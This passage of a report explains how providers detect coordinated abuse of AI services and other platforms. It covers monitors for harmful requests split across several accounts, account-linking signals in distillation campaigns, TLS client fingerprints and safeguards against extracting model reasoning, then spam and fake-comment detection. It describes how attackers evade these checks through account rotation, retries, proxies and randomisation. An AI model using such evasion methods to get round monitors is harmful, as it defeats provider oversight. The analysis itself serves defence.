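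Liao and colleagues also found that a monitor could connect requests that each pursue part of one goal, but that similar requests with different goals made this harder. Their system retrieves the past requests most likely to share a goal with the new one, and a language model judges them together. With five retrieved requests, the system recognised between 59% and 77% of harmful requests, depending on which model judged them. In a store containing 50,000 real chat requests, the closest match shared the new request's goal about 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when the researchers added, for each test request, five others with similar content but different goals. Brown and colleagues' clustering monitor likewise depends on the pieces of an attack sharing detectable features.

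These monitors are therefore most useful for pieces that few innocent people request. The August study's results support this. On the 23 further tasks, with only as many matched innocent requests as attack requests, the running-summary monitor held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, but success rose to 84% with five attempts.

### Evidence that escapes the limit

The proof covers only defences that rely on the log alone, so it no longer applies if a provider gets other evidence or changes what attackers can do. The most direct option is to establish identity reliably. If the provider knows that one person controls all three accounts, it can treat their requests as a single conversation and refuse the last piece. Partial knowledge also helps, since Khilar could identify 96 to 100% of a campaign's accounts from their queries when given 30% of them, although this test used thresholds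 set with hindsight and assumed the campaign's size was known.

Raising the cost of new accounts limits retries. If each attempt passes with probability 0.3, a piece takes 3.3 attempts on average, so three pieces take ten. If every attempt needs a new account, the attack costs almost nothing when accounts are free and about $500 when each one costs $50. A strict limit of two attempts per piece would give the attacker a 13% chance of getting all three. Such limits can work without revealing who the users are. *STAR* (2026) caps how often each registered user can log in anonymously, and *Clear Human Web* (2026) caps how many identities a person can hold, if the credential issuer is honest.

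A provider can also control how people use the answers. If an agent has to work in the provider's sandbox, an isolated computing environment, the provider can observe it combining the pieces. The provider could restrict a security tool to systems that the customer has permission to test, so that an answer is of little use against anyone else. Filtering a crucial detail out of the answers can stop the pieces from fitting together, but it doesn't reveal who will combine them, and innocent users who ask for the same piece lose that detail too.

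## Linking accounts in API abuse: infrastructure, timing and identity

When a provider can't tell from the content of requests that they belong together, it can look for evidence of who sent them. Accounts that one actor controls often share a payment card, network address, software or daily hours of activity, even when their prompts are very different. The limits on monitors that rely on the log alone don't apply to good evidence of this kind.

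The strength of a signal depends on how much more often accounts with a common owner share it than unrelated accounts do. Suppose two accounts with the same owner share a network address 40% of the time, and two unrelated accounts do so 0.1% of the time. A shared address then multiplies the odds of a common owner by 400. But if only one in 10,000 of the pairs the provider compares has a common owner, the odds are still about 25 to 1 against a common owner for a pair that shares an address.

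A second signal can make common ownership more likely than not. Suppose accounts with a common owner open within an hour of each other 50% of the time, and unrelated accounts do so 1% of the time. If two accounts open within an hour of each other, the odds that they share an owner rise by another factor of 50, to 2 to 1. But multiplying is correct only if the two signals are independent among unrelated accounts, and often they aren't. Thirty students who open accounts during a class share a campus address and a sign-up hour for the same reason, so the matching hour adds almost no evidence of a common owner.

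Providers then join linked pairs into groups, which creates the same chaining problem as in text clusters. If an employee runs a few abusive accounts from the office, grouping can link the campaign to the accounts of everyone else who works there.

### What exposed three campaigns

The 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 belonged to three separate campaigns, and different evidence exposed each one.

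| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | synchronised traffic, identical patterns, shared payment methods, request metadata |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | request metadata |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | request metadata, infrastructure, timing |

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest and showed the clearest coordination. Anthropic thought its synchronised traffic suggested load balancing, in which software spreads requests over many accounts. This raises the total speed and keeps each account's traffic modest, but requires the accounts to run on a common schedule.

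Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types that reached Claude by several routes, which made them harder for Anthropic to recognise as one operation. Anthropic identified Moonshot through request metadata, the technical information that accompanies a prompt, which matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also used metadata to trace DeepSeek's campaign to specific researchers. For MiniMax, Anthropic also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans, and it caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

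Shared cards and synchronised traffic show that accounts are linked, but not who owns them. A staff member's profile can identify the owner, but only of the accounts it appears in. The evidence that accounts are linked can therefore be much stronger than the evidence of who owns them, or vice versa. Johnson reports that OpenAI was unsure whether all the activity it disrupted in July was related. OpenAI still attributed a "core cluster" to individuals working for Moonshot, without publishing technical evidence.

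OpenAI said it was withholding further details for security reasons. This is reasonable, because some of these signals stop working once abusers know about them. An operator can easily remove a telltale name from request metadata, for example. But secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking an accusation, and the accused companies' government disputes the claims. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce said on 9 September that the US allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique.

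### What each signal costs to vary

Payment cards are relatively hard to vary because banks normally check who their customers are. Virtual cards, which are card numbers that an issuer generates on request, have made varying them easier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that combined virtual cards with disposable email addresses. Other networks pay with stolen cards, so a card shared by several accounts may belong to a theft victim, or to a finance department that pays for its employees' accounts.

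Network addresses cost less to obtain. The Alibaba accounts used residential proxies, services that pass traffic through ordinary home internet connections, so requests seem to come from many unconnected households. People in those homes may use the same AI service and be wrongly linked to the campaign. Addresses also link innocent people because an office usually has one address for all its staff, and a mobile operator can put thousands of customers behind one. It makes sense to give a shared address less weight the more accounts normally use it.

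Request metadata is very easy to vary once an abuser knows which details matter. Matching on it also links innocent people who use the same software with the same settings, as thousands of developers do when they copy a popular code example.

Varying the timing of requests slows a campaign down. If 1,000 accounts each send one request at a time and each answer takes a minute, the campaign collects 1,000 answers a minute. If each account varies its timing by waiting an average of four minutes after each answer, the campaign collects only 200 a minute, or needs 5,000 accounts to keep its original speed. Innocent programs also send requests at the same time, because many developers schedule jobs for midnight or the top of the hour, and everyone's software resumes at once after an outage.

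A ban can also produce timing evidence. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. If one set of accounts stops sending requests and another suddenly starts sending many similar ones, the timing suggests that the two are connected. A provider that bans accounts one at a time loses much of this evidence. The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes software that switches routes automatically when one is blocked, so the second set of accounts may be with another provider.

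Account creation leaves patterns such as bursts of sign-ups, randomly generated email names and new accounts that immediately run at full capacity. OffSeq's *How fake signups drive AI fraud* describes over 105,000 automated sign-up attempts at AI video services, many of which used disposable email domains. An operator could disguise the burst by spreading sign-ups over weeks, but would then have to delay the campaign and maintain idle accounts. Privacy-conscious people also use disposable addresses, and a training course can produce a burst of sign-ups in an hour.

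Opening accounts sometimes earns money. The identity company Okta studied a reseller offering cheap access to Claude models, and thinks the reseller probably obtained that access through fraudulent registrations with Amazon's cloud service. In July 2026, Amazon was offering new customers $100 in credits, with another $100 for completing certain activities. If an account costs $5 to create, the initial credit is worth twenty times that. Delaying the credit until a customer has a payment history would make opening an account an expense rather than a gain, though honest new customers would also have to wait.

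### How much each account sends

An abuser with many accounts can make each one look lightly used. The table compares traffic per account in five cases, using figures from Anthropic and, in the last row, OpenAI's count of suspicious prompts.

| Campaign | Traffic | Accounts | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | nearly 3 million in a day | over 3,500 | about 860 |
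| Zhipu | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 in 20 days | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarding its own customers' requests | almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Campaign against OpenAI, 24–25 July | 16,000 in 2 days | 4,000 | 2 |

(The figure for Zhipu assumes that the counts of exchanges and accounts cover the same ten days.)

A limit on daily use would have slowed Alibaba and Zhipu but not affected the last three campaigns. Alibaba could not easily have copied their approach, because sending 3 million requests a day at Moonshot's rate per account would have required about 540,000 accounts. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026. A campaign that needs this much data must use either conspicuous accounts or an enormous number of them, so total volume is a fairly stable signal if the monitor can add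 it up across accounts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for high usage relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large company. These checks suit another practice their advisory describes, where companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. The checks would also flag an honest business that moves an existing product to a new provider, because its traffic starts at full volume.

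### Accounts with many people behind them

Links between accounts are easiest to interpret when each account has one user, but proxy networks make that unsafe to assume. These services, which the advisory calls "transfer stations", hold large numbers of accounts and resell access to people who can't or don't want to buy it directly. Anthropic found one that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

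A reseller's network can look like one large campaign because its accounts share cards, addresses and software. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If the provider only wants to stop unauthorised resale, finding the network is enough. To learn how much data Alibaba collected, it has to use the content and timing of individual requests to separate Alibaba's from those of other customers.

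Several people can also share a single account. Anthropic investigated an account used for a grant application for research on poxviruses and found that it served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The account's logins came through proxies that a banned group of accounts had also used. This technical evidence pointed to the reseller who provided the account, but only one customer made the dangerous request. A summary of all the account's activity would have mixed evidence about the reseller with evidence about that customer.

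Some of this traffic involves people who don't know they are part of it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and saved the answers as training data, while those customers thought they were using a Chinese model. Resellers also use stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to its account, so a request may come through a victim's account. Replacing the stolen key would stop the thief and let the customer keep using the account, whereas a ban would punish the victim.

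Legitimate intermediaries cause a similar problem. Aggregators give developers access to several companies' models through one interface, and according to the advisory, some automatically obscure information about their users. Honest developers and distillers then reach the provider by the same route with the same metadata. The provider could require the aggregator to attach a consistent pseudonym to each customer, so that the provider can link a customer's requests without learning the customer's name.

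### Fingerprints of the client program

Even an account with its own card and address has to connect through some program, and how that program opens an encrypted connection can help identify it. Under TLS, the standard that protects most web traffic, the program first sends an unencrypted greeting that lists the settings it supports. The greeting contains no part of the prompt, so rewriting the prompt doesn't change it.

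JA3, a method that engineers at the software company Salesforce published in 2017, turns this greeting into a fingerprint. It records five things as numbers: the TLS version, the encryption methods, the optional features (called extensions), the mathematical curves available for exchanging keys, and the formats for those curves. It keeps each list in the order the program sent it, joins everything into one string and hashes the result. Two copies of the same program with the same settings normally give the same hash.

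JA3's weak point was that its hash depended on the order of the TLS extensions. In 2023, Google's Chrome began to shuffle them for each connection so that servers wouldn't rely on a fixed order, which would have made later changes to TLS harder. A list of 16 extensions can appear in about 21 trillion orders, so one copy of Chrome now produced many different JA3 fingerprints. A defender who treated each new fingerprint as a new program would have counted one ordinary user as many.

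JA4, which the security company FoxIO published the same year, restores a stable value by sorting the extensions before hashing them. Extensions 43, 5 and 10 become 5, 10, 43, so all six possible orders give the same hash. JA4 also sorts the encryption methods and hashes them separately. A short readable part at the front records, among other things, the TLS version and the number of items in each list. If a software update adds an extension but leaves the encryption methods alone, that part of the fingerprint still matches.

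Sorting is a kind of normalisation, like ignoring capital letters in a text, and it has the same drawback of erasing differences, so two programs that differ only in the order of their lists become indistinguishable. Sorting also can't help when the contents of a list change.

A client fingerprint identifies the software that makes a request. Millions of Chrome users can share one, so a match between two accounts is weak evidence of a link unless the fingerprint is rare. A mismatch between the fingerprint and the browser named in the request can be more useful. If the request names Chrome but has the fingerprint of a programming library, the browser name may be false, though a company's security software can also cause this mismatch by opening connections on its employees' behalf.

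Randomising every setting doesn't necessarily hide a client, because randomised fingerprints can themselves look implausible (Dekker, 2026). In real software, one development team chooses the settings together for a particular release, so they depend on one another. Suppose a fingerprint has ten settings with four possible values each, and only 300 of the roughly one million (4^10) combinations occur in real programs. A random choice would then match a real program only about once in 3,500 attempts.

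The random text in spam likewise eventually became evidence against the sender. With client fingerprints, the defender has to know which kinds of randomness are normal. Shuffled extensions became ordinary as soon as a popular browser adopted them. New browser versions, privacy tools and a company's in-house software also produce combinations the defender hasn't seen before, so an unfamiliar fingerprint is a better reason to investigate than to ban.

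### Accounts first, content second

Google's system for video platforms combines account linkage with a content check. Mathur and colleagues designed it for networks that use generative AI to vary their videos, so it first looks for accounts that probably share an operator or an automated script. It uses signals such as infrastructure, API usage and the timing of activity.

Links between accounts are not enough for enforcement, so a second component checks whether the channels carry similar synthetic content. One model condenses material such as video text, important words in titles, and the pace of uploads into a short summary. A second model uses the summary to score the whole channel. The system can act automatically if the score is high enough and approves the channel if the score is low enough. Human reviewers get the cases in between.

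This order saves computing time because the system can make one decision about a group instead of examining every video separately. It also protects a lone creator who experiments with AI, since the system mainly targets coordinated production. A small media company with six channels that all use a synthetic narrator is less protected, because its accounts are linked and its content is repetitive.

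Mathur and colleagues report precision and recall for both automatic decisions.

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | violates the rules | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | approved | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content and nudity | violates the rules | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content and nudity | approved | 88% | 95% |
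| Shocking or gory content, child safety | approved | 72% | 95% |

The threshold for marking a channel as violating is deliberately high. About five of every 100 channels the classifier marks are marked wrongly, but the high threshold also makes it miss almost a third of the channels with violating sexual content. Approval instead favors passing acceptable items over catching violations. In the child safety category, the classifier approved 95% of the acceptable items, but 28% of everything it approved should not have passed, which is a high error rate for such a sensitive category.

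These figures cover only the content classifier, so they don't give the recall of the whole system, which also depends on how well accounts are grouped. If the grouping found half of the networks that post synthetic stories, and the classifier recognised 83% of the channels in them, automatic enforcement would reach about 42% of the channels. Mathur and colleagues report that reviewers overturned fewer than 1% of decisions. Possible reasons this is lower than the classifier's 5% error rate are that the accounts also had to be linked, or that some people who lost a channel never appealed.

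### Account limits, identity checks and mistaken bans

A provider can make linkage harder to avoid by limiting how many accounts may share a card or device. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) that OpenAI began doing this for paid accounts around 2 November. If the limit were three accounts per card, 15,000 paid accounts would need at least 5,000 cards. The provider wouldn't have to decide which accounts are abusive, but the limit would also stop a parent or small business from paying for a fourth account with the same card.

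Banning accounts without checking identity often has only a temporary effect. In one case, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to AI models. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. Such programmes offer cheaper or broader access based on what applicants claim about themselves, so applicants have more to gain by lying.

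Checking a student's university address is much less intrusive than asking every customer for a passport, but it proves less, because one student can sell access to others and a thief can take over a genuine account. A passport check is harder for the same person to pass repeatedly, but it excludes people without suitable documents and creates a store of sensitive data. A sensible compromise is to ask for stronger proof only when someone wants high volumes or access to risky capabilities, since most people need neither.

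OpenAI also bans groups of linked accounts together. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's November disclosure, says it bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Banning the whole group prevents the operator from moving to the next account, but it multiplies the harm from a wrong link. If OpenAI banned 20,000 accounts in a week and 99% of the bans were correct, it would still have banned 200 accounts by mistake.

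Users complained of a wave of bans on 8 November. 机器之心 relays reports that the bans hit resold and shared accounts hardest, but also affected student accounts and accounts whose owners said they had never shared or resold anything. OpenAI had not confirmed a mass ban at that point, and users may not have described their own behaviour accurately. In an earlier case, though, the company restored a security researcher's account after 11 days and apologised. A wrongly banned user can lose access to unfinished work and client material, so a quick appeal matters.

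The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful. This avoids alerting the operator, although their advisory describes campaigns that test answer quality to detect such measures. In one respect this is worse than a ban for a wrongly suspected customer, who can't appeal a decision they don't know about. They may conclude that the model is bad, or rely on an answer that the provider has deliberately weakened.

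### What reduced the harvest

The best results against distillation in late 2026 came mainly from protecting the model's reasoning, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Distillers want this text because it teaches a smaller model how to solve a problem. Anthropic found that a model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许's report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI ran a similar comparison, and 新智元 reports that full reasoning generally produced better results on cybersecurity tests.

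The fall of around 90 to 99% that Anthropic announced in October is in the number of reasoning tokens that distillers extract. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that they now extract 10 to 100 times fewer, and connects the fall to restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning. The figure doesn't mean that Anthropic now finds 90 to 99% of fraudulent accounts. Distillers can still learn from final answers and summaries. The score of 71.8% suggests that these are useful for training, though how much the smaller model gained from them depends on its score before training.

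许 describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access without trying to identify distillers, so it works even when their accounts look innocent. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history they send to certain new models, which closes a route that distillers had used to recover protected reasoning. Older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. For one of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced.

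The second layer is a classifier that detects and blocks attempts to extract reasoning. Anthropic says the classifier's false positive rate is below 0.1%. It relies on the purpose of each request, so it works without linking accounts. The third layer makes repeated attempts harder and more expensive. Accounts that keep trying get stricter usage limits, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged for blocked requests if the safeguard that blocked them has a false positive rate below 0.1%.

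Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some within two hours of their first attempt. Banning an account quickly limits what it can collect. But the number of bans doesn't show how many of a campaign's accounts remained active or how soon replacements arrived, so it can't be converted into a share of the 90 to 99%.

OpenAI's results separate the two effects more clearly. In its internal tests, the average success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report. 新智元 adds that OpenAI used six AI models as attackers. These tests measured how well the newer model resists extraction and did not involve linking accounts.

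Linking accounts still matters when the success rate is that low, because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 2% in ten attempts and about 86% in a thousand. Anthropic saw one company send over 12,000 requests to find out which approaches would work. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Limits on an account, or on a group of linked accounts, reduce the number of attempts, and charging for failures means retries aren't free.

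许 reports that some legitimate developers have to update their software because of the restriction on editing conversation history. The classifier also blocks a few legitimate requests, and the customer pays for them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer who sends 10,000 legitimate requests a day would have ten blocked each day. The rate is probably higher for people who study how models reason, because their requests look more like extraction attempts than most.

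Anthropic also gave up income. It says it turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, and that a company in its position has a financial incentive to do nothing. Distillers can respond to safeguards by switching models. Anthropic watched Zhipu abandon an attempt to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills after the model's safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and to another US company's leading model because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker.

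## What rewriting leaves unchanged in spam, comments and other submissions

Operators of mail filters and government comment portals have much less information about their senders than AI companies have about their customers. Most senders have no account and pay nothing, so most of the evidence has to come from the messages. Rewriting destroys only some of that evidence. An advertisement still has to lead its reader to a seller who can take money. Software that varies a message often works from a template, and the rewriting tool may leave recurring patterns in the text.

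### Where the money goes

In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) traced spam to the sellers' banks. Between August and October 2010 they collected almost a billion links from spam, which used nearly 18 million domain names. They visited the sites, grouped similar ones and identified the business behind each group. They concentrated on sellers of medicines, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed over 100 orders to see which banks received the money. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in this spam.

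The people who send spam seldom run the shops it advertises. They work on commission for affiliate programmes, businesses that supply the shop pages, take the card payments and have the goods shipped. Quite different messages from many senders can therefore lead to the same checkout. A bank is also much harder to replace than anything else a seller needs, because few banks want such customers.

| What the seller needs | Alternatives in 2011 | Cost of a replacement |
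|---|---|---|
| Domain name | about 900 accredited registrars | often under $1 when bought in bulk |
| Web hosting | thousands of providers | from about $30 a month |
| Bank that accepts card payments | a small number of willing banks | setup fees and a delay of days or weeks |

The delay matters more than the fees. A shop that takes $10,000 a day loses about $70 in sales if it goes ten minutes without a domain name, and $50,000 if it goes five days without a bank. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for four months after the study. Many programmes changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they hadn't seen before.

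A mail filter can't use the bank's name because it doesn't appear in the message. Somebody has to buy something to identify the bank. One order can be enough to identify it for a whole programme, because shops in the same programme nearly always used the same bank.

Card companies and brand owners soon tried this. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules on high-risk sellers, and brand owners began placing test orders and filing complaints about the merchant accounts, which are the bank accounts that receive card payments. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, tracked the accounts of 40 programmes over two years. The table shows what happened when they next tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

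| Next purchase | After no complaint (185 accounts) | After a complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| failed | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly forced programmes to change banks and seldom stopped sales altogether. Changing banks is expensive because banks hold back part of a risky seller's income to cover refunds, and a seller whose account closes often forfeits that money. McCoy and colleagues say the sum could exceed $1 million. Complaints did more damage to sellers of counterfeit software, where 6 of the 16 accounts that drew a complaint had no working successor, compared with 8 of the 44 that didn't. These numbers are small, and the brand owners chose their targets, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. In the sellers' forums, which the researchers could read, one participant wrote that all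 the software programmes had closed. The researchers think this effort worked because the complaints covered every programme and continued each time a programme changed accounts.

The medicine sellers changed what had exposed them, but they lost customers by doing so. Some began to demand identity documents from new customers to keep investigators out, and one affiliate complained that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Others replaced brand-name drugs with generic ones, which fewer customers would recognise.

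Later reports are less encouraging. WUSF (2016) describes an investigation of counterfeit goods in which 97% of purchases led to three large Chinese banks. Visa passed on complaints and the banks closed the accounts, but the sellers returned immediately, often with the same web address and bank. The banks' large amount of legitimate business also limited how hard Visa could push them. A talk at USENIX (2016), a computing conference, describes "bullet-proof" card processors that had become essential to sellers of counterfeits. A small number of banks is a bottleneck only if someone can get those banks to act against the sellers.

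### AkiraBot

Destinations and payments don't depend on wording, so they should survive as signals even when a language model writes each message from scratch. *AkiraBot* (2025), a report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a program that generated spam this way. The program used the contact forms and chat windows of small businesses' websites to advertise a dubious service for improving a site's search ranking. It gave text from each site to an OpenAI model, which wrote a message that mentioned what the business did. The program targeted over 420,000 sites and got its message through to at least 80,000.

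A filter that compared wording would have found little repeated text, but every message had to tell the business owner where to buy the service. SentinelLABS lists 34 domain names connected with the campaign, an average of over 2,300 successfully spammed sites per domain. All but five are variations on two brand names, Akira and ServiceWrap. The operator switched between the domains, so blocking one would not have stopped messages that used the others, but SentinelLABS still considers the domains the easiest thing to block.

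OpenAI was better placed than the website owners to detect the spam. Every version of the program that SentinelLABS found used one of two OpenAI keys and the same login for a proxy network. A business owner saw one polite, apparently personal message, but the requests for hundreds of thousands of them would have reached OpenAI under those two keys. OpenAI disabled the key involved after SentinelLABS reported it.

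Some of these signals are much harder to change than others. The operator can easily replace a key or a domain name. Replacing a brand is harder, because a customer who looks up the new one will find nothing, and it would need new reviews. Both Akira and ServiceWrap had many five-star reviews on Trustpilot. The reviewers tended to have written just one earlier review, one to five days before, and SentinelLABS suspects that the operator invented some of the reviews.

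Spammers can also hide a destination behind a link to a reputable site. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) ran mail from several botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, through a commercial spam filter. The filter caught only 7.5% of the mail from one botnet, whose links to a pharmacy passed through google.com. A filter can't block Google to stop a pharmacy, but it can follow a link to the page where it ends. That takes more work than reading the address, and almost a third of the links that Levchenko and colleagues visited redirected to another address.

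Some spam needs no link. A message promoting a cheap stock works if readers buy the stock through their own brokers, and a comment on a proposed regulation doesn't need to direct readers to a seller. In these cases the defender has to rely on the text.

### Working out the template

The botnets that Pitsillidis and colleagues studied wrote their mail from templates. A template is a form letter with gaps. The software fills some gaps with random characters and others with a phrase from a fixed list, called a dictionary, and leaves everything else as it is. The researchers' system, Judo, reconstructs the template from the messages. Suppose it receives these three:

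- Great watches from $49! Code: xk2f
- Superb watches from $49! Code: p9qa
- Great watches from $49! Code: 7bnm

The system first looks for anchors, which are stretches of at least six characters that occur in every message in the same order. Here the anchor is " watches from $49! Code: ". It then examines what comes between and around the anchors. The opening word is always one of two, so the system treats it as a dictionary. The code is different every time, so it counts as random characters. The result is a pattern:

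(Great or Superb) watches from $49! Code: (letters and digits)

Three messages would be too few in practice, because the spammer's list might also contain "Splendid". The system therefore accepts a list as complete only when every entry has appeared often enough.

A template records where a message's wording may change, whereas shingle similarity falls with every changed word. If copies of a message vary only in the same twenty words, they all fit the template. An ordinary message almost never fits, because it would have to contain every anchor (the fixed text around those words) in the right order.

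Pitsillidis and colleagues tested Judo on 10,676 real templates from the Storm botnet. For each template, Judo built a pattern from 1,000 messages, and they checked that pattern against 4,000 more. The patterns missed none of the messages that advertised medicines or spread the botnet itself. For 99% of the stock spam templates, they missed at most 0.22% of messages. Stock spam was harder because the messages were short, contained no link and consisted entirely of phrases from long lists. With 500 messages instead of 1,000, Judo could produce a safe pattern for only 82% of the stock templates.

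In a more realistic test, the researchers learned patterns from one infected computer and used them to filter mail from others in the same botnet. Using 100 messages to learn each pattern, Judo missed between 0.13% and 1.13% of the spam from four botnets, and it matched nothing in several large collections of legitimate mail. Where speed was measured, an infected computer sent over 100 messages a minute, so a pattern could be ready within about a minute of a new template appearing.

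That false positive rate depends on where the messages came from. The researchers ran the infected computers, so they knew that everything these computers sent was spam. An API provider or a comment portal has to learn templates from mixed traffic. There, a template is good evidence that messages have a common source, but not that the source is abusive, because many templates will belong to legitimate users, such as a company that wraps every customer question in the same instructions.

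Spammers could have made their templates harder to infer, but Pitsillidis and colleagues thought that more complicated templates would be harder to write and test, and that a sales pitch has to be roughly grammatical to sell anything. They were more worried that spammers would give each computer its own template, which would take little effort and leave the message just as persuasive.

A language model can now do much of the rewriting work that defenders expected to deter spammers. AkiraBot's template was a general outline that the model turned into a new message each time, so the messages may not all share any run of characters. Each message still follows the outline, describing the recipient's site and then offering to improve its search ranking. Judo can't recognise that pattern, but an embedding or a summary might.

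### Twenty-two million comments

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received over 22 million public comments on its 2017 proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The Pew Research Center (2017) found that only 6% of the comments were unique, and that on nine occasions more than 75,000 arrived in the same second. Such a burst must come from software, but it isn't necessarily fraudulent, because an advocacy group that collects signatures for weeks and then uploads them all at once would also produce one. Three of the nine bursts contained versions of a popular message supporting net neutrality, and the other six contained messages opposing it.

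The data scientist Jeff Kao looked for campaigns that had avoided exact repetition. His analysis, published on HackerNoon (2017), first used hashes to remove exact copies, which left 2,955,182 different texts. He then averaged the embeddings of the words in each text and clustered these averages. He found nearly 150 clusters and fewer than 800,000 comments outside them.

The largest cluster in favour of repeal had 1.3 million comments. Almost every one was worded differently, but they all made the same argument in the same slightly stiff tone. When Kao lined up the sentences, he found that software had filled a template with synonyms. Where one comment had "a light-touch approach", others had "a free-market policy" or "a hands-off framework".

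According to Quartz, the template had about 20 places where the wording changed. If each place had three options, the template could produce 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, different comments. Software that drew 1.3 million of these at random would produce about 240 identical pairs and almost certainly no comment that appeared three times. Kao's data fit this well, since some comments appeared twice and none more often.

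The same arithmetic explains why comparing strings worked badly. Two comments from such a template agree in a third of the 20 places on average, but they agree in two neighbouring places only one time in nine, so they share few long runs of words. Kao says that clustering by meaning found a campaign that typical string matching would have missed. He then had to go back to the wording to show that the cluster came from a template, because comments from a million people who agreed with one another would also be close in meaning.

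The New York Attorney General spent several more years on the case and found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021). About 8.5 million came from a campaign for repeal that the broadband industry paid for. A single college student in California apparently submitted another 7.7 million supporting net neutrality, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three marketing firms that produced fake comments for the industry campaign agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud.

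Kao's 1.3 million comments are about 7% of the Attorney General's total. He suspected that there were several million more but couldn't confirm it from the text. A comment is fake if the person named on it didn't agree to send it, and no one can tell that from a template. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) points out that even a fill-in-the-blank comment isn't necessarily fraudulent if a real person chose the words and signed it. A portal that rejected every cluster of similar comments would also reject those from everyone who had signed a form letter.

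The direct way to find out whether people submitted the comments under their names is to ask them. Kao later joined a project that emailed commenters who had given an address to check this, as he described in a second post on HackerNoon. Such a survey can be small. If half the comments in a cluster were sent without permission, the chance that 20 randomly chosen people would all confirm theirs is about one in a million. But silence is hard to interpret, because invented people never reply, and real people may ignore the email or have forgotten what they signed.

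Schneier on Security (2021), the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, attributes the discovery of the fake comments to their crudeness and warns that AI can generate convincing ones at scale. A campaign with a language model doesn't need a list of synonyms and loses almost nothing by giving each comment its own argument, anecdote and tone. Each comment must still take a position, but that doesn't distinguish it from an honest one. It also needs a name to pass as a citizen's view. The name is the hardest part to vary safely, because contacting the named person can reveal that they didn't write the comment or don't exist. The local officials in Ohio who received seemingly fake comments against renewable energy could check a few dozen names this way, whether a person or a model wrote the text.

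### Traces of the rewriting

Paraphrasing software can leave marks on the text it rewrites. The best-known examples come from scientific papers. In 2021, Guillaume Cabanac, Cyril Labbé and Alexander Magazinov drew attention to what they called tortured phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for artificial intelligence and "colossal information" for big data. Somebody had probably put existing text through software that replaced technical terms word by word. Hardly anyone in the field would write such phrases, so a program can search papers for known examples and pass the results to a human reader.

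Tortured phrases disappear once the writer switches from a crude paraphraser to a language model, which keeps fixed terms such as "artificial intelligence" intact. Sellers of counterfeit medicine lost customers when they changed how they took payment, but a writer who makes this switch loses nothing and gets a more readable paper. Tortured phrases are therefore more useful for finding old misconduct than new. They don't prove misconduct, because a researcher with weak English may have used a paraphraser to polish honest work.

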